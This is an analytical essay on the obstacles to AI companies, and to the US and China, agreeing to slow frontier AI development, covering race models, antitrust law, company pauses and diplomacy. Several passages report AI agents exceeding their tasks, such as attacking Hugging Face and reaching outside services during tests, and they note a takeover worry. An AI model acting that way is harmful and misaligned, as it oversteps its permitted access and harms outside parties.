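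Researchers have since studied how people play games of this kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which fits the theoretical worry about laggards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a similar race and finds that the models follow more extreme policies.

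In the game the models played, an unsafe step moves a company forward 1.5 units and a safe step moves it 1. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but may then suffer a setback, and each unsafe step it took makes the setback more likely. Only the winner faces this risk, so the game leaves out the shared catastrophe that gives real rivals a common reason to stop, and it can't show how well they would keep to a halt.

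### More developers, more chances of a breach

Most of these models have two or three players, but an agreement among many developers can fail if any one of them breaks it. Suppose five developers agree to a halt, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking it in any year. The probability that all five keep it for one year is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 percent. For ten years it is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 percent, even though each developer has an 82 percent chance of keeping the agreement that long. The ten-year figure for the group would be 67 percent with two developers and 13 percent with ten.

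Enforcement can make a halt much more likely to last. If penalties cut each developer's yearly chance of a breach to 0.5 percent, the chance that all five keep the halt for ten years is 78 percent. If the yearly chance stays at 2 percent but inspectors catch and reverse half of the breaches in time, the chance of a decade without a lasting breach is about 60 percent. Doing both raises it to 88 percent.

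Developers also don't act independently, since the same war scare or scientific discovery could tempt all of them at once. If each still had a 2 percent chance of breaking the halt each year, but they always broke it in the same years, the halt would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years, although any failure would involve everyone. If no two ever broke it in the same year, the chance would be 35 percent, so independence is already close to the worst case.

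If one breach leads the other four developers to follow, the chance of ten years without any breach is still 36 percent, but a single breach would restart the whole race. Developers that expect this may quietly prepare for it, and those preparations can push each developer's yearly chance of a breach above 2 percent.

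## What stops AI companies from slowing down together

By early December 2026, no leading AI company had announced an agreement with a rival to slow down, although several chief executives had said that the industry should do so. A few companies had slowed down alone, mostly for a matter of weeks.

### What a company risks by slowing

The leading company may be only a few months ahead of the next one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

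*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, if two companies start level and one stops for *t* months, the other's models will be able to complete tasks roughly 2<sup>*t*/4</sup> times as long as the paused company's models can. That is about 27 percent longer after six weeks and twice as long after four months. The gap would be smaller if the paused company continued some of its research, but larger if the other used its better models to speed up its own.

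Slowing can also cost money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It then listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) called the largest listing in history. Investors may not always punish a delay. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning one made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the news.

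If a company slows down, researchers who want to train the largest models can leave for one that is still training them, and they will take a good deal of knowledge with them. But many people say they joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and a company that looked reckless might lose people like them.

The hardest pressure to counter is the belief that a less careful company would take the lead if a more careful one paused. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's policy research arm, wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. Felstead points out that every company may think itself more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, and the belief supports what they already have a financial reason to do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute,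 a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

### The legal risk of an agreement

Even companies that trusted one another completely might break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever justification the companies offer. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because firms that jointly produce less can charge more. If AI companies agreed to stop developing and releasing models, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

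The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which works like this:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

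If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

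A pause needs firm commitments, shared information, checks and penalties to keep companies from cheating. But the same features would help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a good defence. In 1978 an engineering society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because such bidding would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards an AI pause, because AI's possible harms are catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction.

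He also quotes a 1984 case about televised college football for the rule against limiting output. The court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its teams, but it still struck down the restrictions. AI companies could similarly argue that safe development can't exist without some agreement among developers. Their lawyers would have to weigh that untested argument against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow a federal decision not to sue.

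The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors. Felstead suggests they could publish guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. An earlier article in Lawfare also proposed safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that cooperate on safety within set conditions. The cleanest remedy would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but Felstead considers this the least likely in the near term. He doesn't want a general exemption because it could become cover for ordinary collusion.

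Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' behaviour. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, or from joining its rivals in lobbying for a law that binds them all.

### Companies that slowed alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes some sense, because a company that pauses while level with a rival may let the rival take the lead. But it releases Anthropic from pausing in a close race, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety.

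In June the Anthropic Institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. No joint pause followed. Tech Trenches called the statement a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

OpenAI's pauses came after accidents. During a test in July 2026, a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks where it was meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

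In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in a second pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to several incidents, including one that month in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost", but they didn't say how large the cost was or how long the pause lasted. They also complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

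Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its models also breached outside organizations during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to similar accidents, and neither described pausing as part of a deal. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop valuable work when its own systems have just misbehaved, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

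Anthropic's next delay is therefore a better test. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had, on its own, moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

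Anthropic slowed down somewhat but didn't stop. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay. Dozens of technical employees moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The company also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait could grow over time. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later, without a matching delay.

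Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November. The best evidence that the delay was real is the share prospectus of 26 October, which already said that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought legal trouble. It also shows that Anthropic made the decision, and described it to investors as a risk, before its shares began trading.

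### What rivals signed and endorsed

In July 2026, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

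Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures in the first days. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Such senior people at rival companies rarely agree publicly that they may need to slow down, but they asked only for tools that would make slowing possible and gave up nothing themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

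In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had once seen little point in this, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

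Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check how they trained their models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

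Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as well. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". None of these endorsements limited how fast the endorser's own company would go.

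A company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy, but loses no development time unless their findings lead it to stop. Companies have found even this promise difficult to keep. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, says the laboratories are withholding fully employee-like access from evaluators to protect trade secrets.

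### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy more than this. He calls the process a "race to the top", and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When many groups can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it.
2. A careful company can develop safety methods and publish them for others to use.
3. Its reputation for care helps it attract staff and customers, so competitors adopt its practices to keep up.
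4. The whole industry therefore becomes safer than it would have been without that company.

Amodei believes competition can strongly encourage AI companies to adopt responsible practices, although it also drives a race to the bottom. He doesn't mean that companies should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main evidence comes from hiring. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice influenced their choice. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

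Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads the field, but that leading also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a company can still have some influence when it is behind.

Mowshowitz responds to both admissions. He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, encourages others to race too. Setting an example is a weak reason to race if Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, as he believes, particularly when a company could set much the same example from second place. He also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice because they think their new employer wants to hear it. His more fundamental objection is that Amodei gives little argument for the claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Copying the most careful company won't be enough if no company yet knows how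 to control superintelligence.

The events of 2026 support a modest version of Amodei's claim. OpenAI matched the promise to admit evaluators. Anthropic also followed OpenAI: after OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predicted text, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that companies rarely share such data. But these were acts of disclosure, and rivals have been much slower to copy a costly delay, which job candidates and customers can hardly see. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence speeds up the field, so it is impossible to say whether the copied practices make up for the acceleration.

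### A voluntary accord and no binding limit

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It brought together more competitors than any company's pledge had, but the companies made promises about how they supervise their work, and none of them gave up development time.

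Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company backing out could put the public at risk.

As of early December, no binding American rule limited the pace of frontier AI development. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them decide how fast to work. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy that law and kept its own scaling policy as the one it actually follows. If so, this suggests that requiring companies to publish frameworks may not be enough to restrain them.

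### Two proposals for limits

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for firmer rules on 30 November, but in July they had disagreed about who should enforce such rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

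Amodei now set out five principles for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use.
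3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait.
5. Safety standards would rise with capability, and the authorities could block training or deployment of a model that didn't meet them.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. If each generation needs its predecessor's help, a wait of *w* days allows at most 365/*w* generations a year, however fast the AI works. Anthropic's 14-day trial would allow up to 26, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Major models now come months apart, so the 14-day wait hardly limits anything, but either wait would slow development greatly if AI could build its successor in a few days.

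A company might get around the limit by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait. It might also label capability research as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own trial. Inspectors would therefore have to check both how long the wait lasted and what a model was doing during it.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold.

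| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal law, which states could strengthen | Standards shared by developers |
| Enforcer | Public authorities, with licensed testers | None named |
| Evidence of compliance | Risk assessments, tests, audits, evaluators and waiting periods | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| Consequence of a breach | The authorities could block training, internal use or release | None stated |

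Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, reflects how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has *N* tokens and the model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the correct token in position *i*. The model's loss is *L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)/*N*, and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until it had adequate safeguards.

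Pachocki acknowledges that these numbers are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model has an average loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4. If the other's divides it into 200, those figures are 2.5 and about 12.2. The companies could solve this problem by measuring loss per character on the same text, but an inspector would still need to run the test, since outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published from its internal code.

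Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore obey the limit while making its models considerably more dangerous. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but says a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

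Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is sensible because they report that monitoring has become harder as models have improved. But someone has to decide whether a company has met the requirement. Pachocki suggested that laboratories could each adopt the same limits individually. This would carry less antitrust risk than a formal agreement, but it would also make it easier for a laboratory to withdraw. The law Amodei proposes would avoid both the antitrust risk and the easy withdrawal.

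A law might still be weak. Mowshowitz supports required risk reports and testing but doubts that either would constrain companies much, since a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing is not enough and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Either kind of law would need Congress to act, and Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up.

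## What stops the United States and China from agreeing to a halt

After Amodei published his plan for pacing in September 2026, he said on American television that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the remark, along with House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. An American law could bind Anthropic and OpenAI equally, but not a laboratory in Hangzhou. That would take an agreement between the two governments, and no higher authority exists to make either keep its word.

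### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both end up worse off, even if neither meant to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive because it can't threaten anyone a hundred miles away. AI is much more ambiguous, since a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

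On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He may have meant this as purely defensive, but officials in Beijing heard a country with far more computing power promise to stay ahead indefinitely while limiting China's access to chips. They have good reason to build up their own chip industry, which Americans can then cite as a sign that China intends to overtake them.

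Even an offer to talk can look like a tactic to the other side. Before the two presidents met in September, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

Belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes all this worse, because it makes coming second look more harmful. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is secretly rushing towards superintelligence. Hurrying would mean a loss of 5 units through accidents and expense, but would keep the government from coming second. If coming second means a loss of 20 units, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2, so the government should not hurry. If coming second means permanent domination, a loss of 200 units, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, so the government should hurry on the same evidence. The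 chance of a secret rush above which hurrying is justified falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. President Trump seems to hold something like the second view. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same title as the employees' statement, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

A large lead may not reassure the country that has it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably. No one had a clear answer. Many worried about Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Some also feared that Chinese scientists were going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American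 institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. That seems right if people want the lead as protection against a threat they can't measure. But some of the worry is reasonable, because China may be better at putting AI to use in factories or weapons, and the United States might then need better models just to stay even.

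### Different terms for the leader and the follower

Even if both governments wanted a halt, they would have to agree on where to stop. If each country stopped where it was, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted. If both accepted a common ceiling at the American level, Chinese companies could keep working until they reached it, and the lead would disappear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the two countries and list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so they consider that loss minor, but an American president who doubts the danger would not.

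Chips are a second difficulty, because the country with more of them could restart faster if a halt broke down. China would therefore probably ask the United States to relax its export controls as part of any deal, but the United States would want to keep the controls in case the deal failed.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar flaw. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. This stopped an expensive building race, but many Japanese officers resented formally accepting a smaller fleet. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. The precedent offers some hope, because fourteen years of restraint would be extremely valuable in AI. But a country that is behind may sign such an agreement and later leave it.

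Beijing has read the American pacing proposals as an attempt to keep China behind. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". One telecom expert told Global Times that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". The expert also predicted that no company would really slow down, but Anthropic's later delay at least partly contradicts this.

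The Chinese complaint has a basis in what Amodei wrote. He called for slower progress at home, along with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have room to slow down. Anthropic has separately urged policymakers to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race. There is a case for this, since a leader with a comfortable margin can be more cautious. But that margin would put China at a disadvantage and give it nothing in return.

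Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The US government has not made an offer that would restrain both countries equally, and if Schaefer is right, China's hostile answer to Amodei is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

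### What the governments agreed and refused in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation when they met in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks that followed as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. After a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and the two sides would meet again by November. The White House also promised a channel for AI incidents in the announcement, which is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

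If American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an early call through the channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A government may also prefer to hide an accident. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer and her host discussed how China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information after a serious AI incident.

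Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

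Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. By the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account named no specific safety mechanism. The American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting.

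Americans know of the main result from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It would go further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, it is unclear what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries defined which decisions must stay with people.

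Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which probably made it easier to reach. Keeping a person in charge of an attack doesn't require either country to train a weaker model, while a halt would affect the competition directly.

Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". If the quotation is accurate, he may object to worldwide rules more than to a limited agreement with China. Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on how capable its models can be or how fast they are developed. Their next chance is in mid-December, when the two presidents are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

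### Slowing down alone

No agreement is near. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued that the country in second place would then carry on as before.

Few supporters of a pause want the United States to pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, who wants AI companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. But a one-sided slowdown is a concern with milder policies too, because a law like the one Amodei wants would slow American companies without binding Chinese ones.

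In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published the most detailed attempt to work out the consequences. It puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and says China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Chinese models have matched American ones about seven months after release, on average.
2. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Going by past trends, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.
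3. Distillation therefore seems to win back roughly half of the lead. Chinese companies also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and for others to prove which methods work.
4. If American progress slows, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. It says that limiting what American companies can use in research would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Making those companies wait longer before they release a model, it says, might leave the lead unchanged or even increase it.

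The estimates in the second step suggest that limits on computing may shorten the American lead less than one would expect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds 13/4, or 3.25, months to the lead. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their lead before any copying would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If copying still halved that lead, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. Giving up three quarters of their computing power would leave them just over three months ahead. These figures assume that the past relation between computing power and progress holds.

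How long a lead lasts also depends on how much the country behind slows down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. If American companies work at a fraction *s* of that pace and Chinese companies at a fraction *c*, China catches up after 7/(*c* − *s*) months.

| American pace | Chinese pace unchanged | Chinese pace falls to three quarters |
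|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | About 9 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 28 months | Never |

This mostly removes the apparent conflict between MIRI's researchers and ChinaTalk. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in roughly 13 or 14 months by ChinaTalk's estimate, even if they learned nothing from American work during the stop. Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades. But a moderate slowdown could last for years without giving China the lead.

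Other estimates of the lead are broadly similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports three to six months, which one researcher thinks could almost double without distillation. The Global Times article cites a gap of only 2.7 percent in overall performance, from Stanford's AI Index. That may be consistent with the other estimates, because a difference of a few points can represent months of work if the best models all score close to full marks on a test.

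The ChinaTalk analysis bases its estimate of what distillation contributes on scarce evidence, such as experiments by DeepSeek. The American lead may also be larger than it appears, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. The analysis adds two months to account for this, but that figure is the author's personal estimate.

Distillation may also soon matter less. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but supporters of an American slowdown could then expect it to slow China less, because Chinese companies would already be working mostly on their own.

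The gap may also be smaller than average where it matters most. Chinese companies seem to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little help. MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February. AI systems also need coding skills to help build their successors or break into computers. If the United States restricted the use of AI in AI research and China didn't, past trends might be a poor guide to what followed.

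A lead is also more useful at some times than at others. If American companies use theirs up by slowing down on today's models, they may have none left at a more dangerous stage, when they badly need a few extra months. Someone who expects that stage within a year or two should slow down now only if the time produces better safety methods or helps bring about an agreement. Over a longer period, the chip gap could also shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production.

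On this evidence, the United States' present lead is probably large enough for it to adopt testing requirements and moderate limits on the speed of development without a treaty, but it is too small for a long halt.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Chinese companies certainly compete hard, but it is much less clear that they or their government are hurrying chiefly to reach AGI first.

The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the case that China isn't racing the United States to superintelligence. It describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models, works on its own chips, and tries to win by using AI in robots, drones and factories. The essay also says that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they couldn't be so relaxed about letting the United States get there first. This is far too sweeping for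 a country with many laboratories and ministries, but it fits some of what they do. For example, most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, which the government would have a strong reason to stop if it expected AGI to decide who ruled the world.

But there are other explanations for that. Free models help a company in second place win users and undercut more expensive rivals. Such a company might well become more secretive if it took the lead.

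Spending is also inconclusive. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year. But Chan attributes much of the Chinese lag to export controls and a shortage of capital, so Chinese companies may want to spend more than they can.

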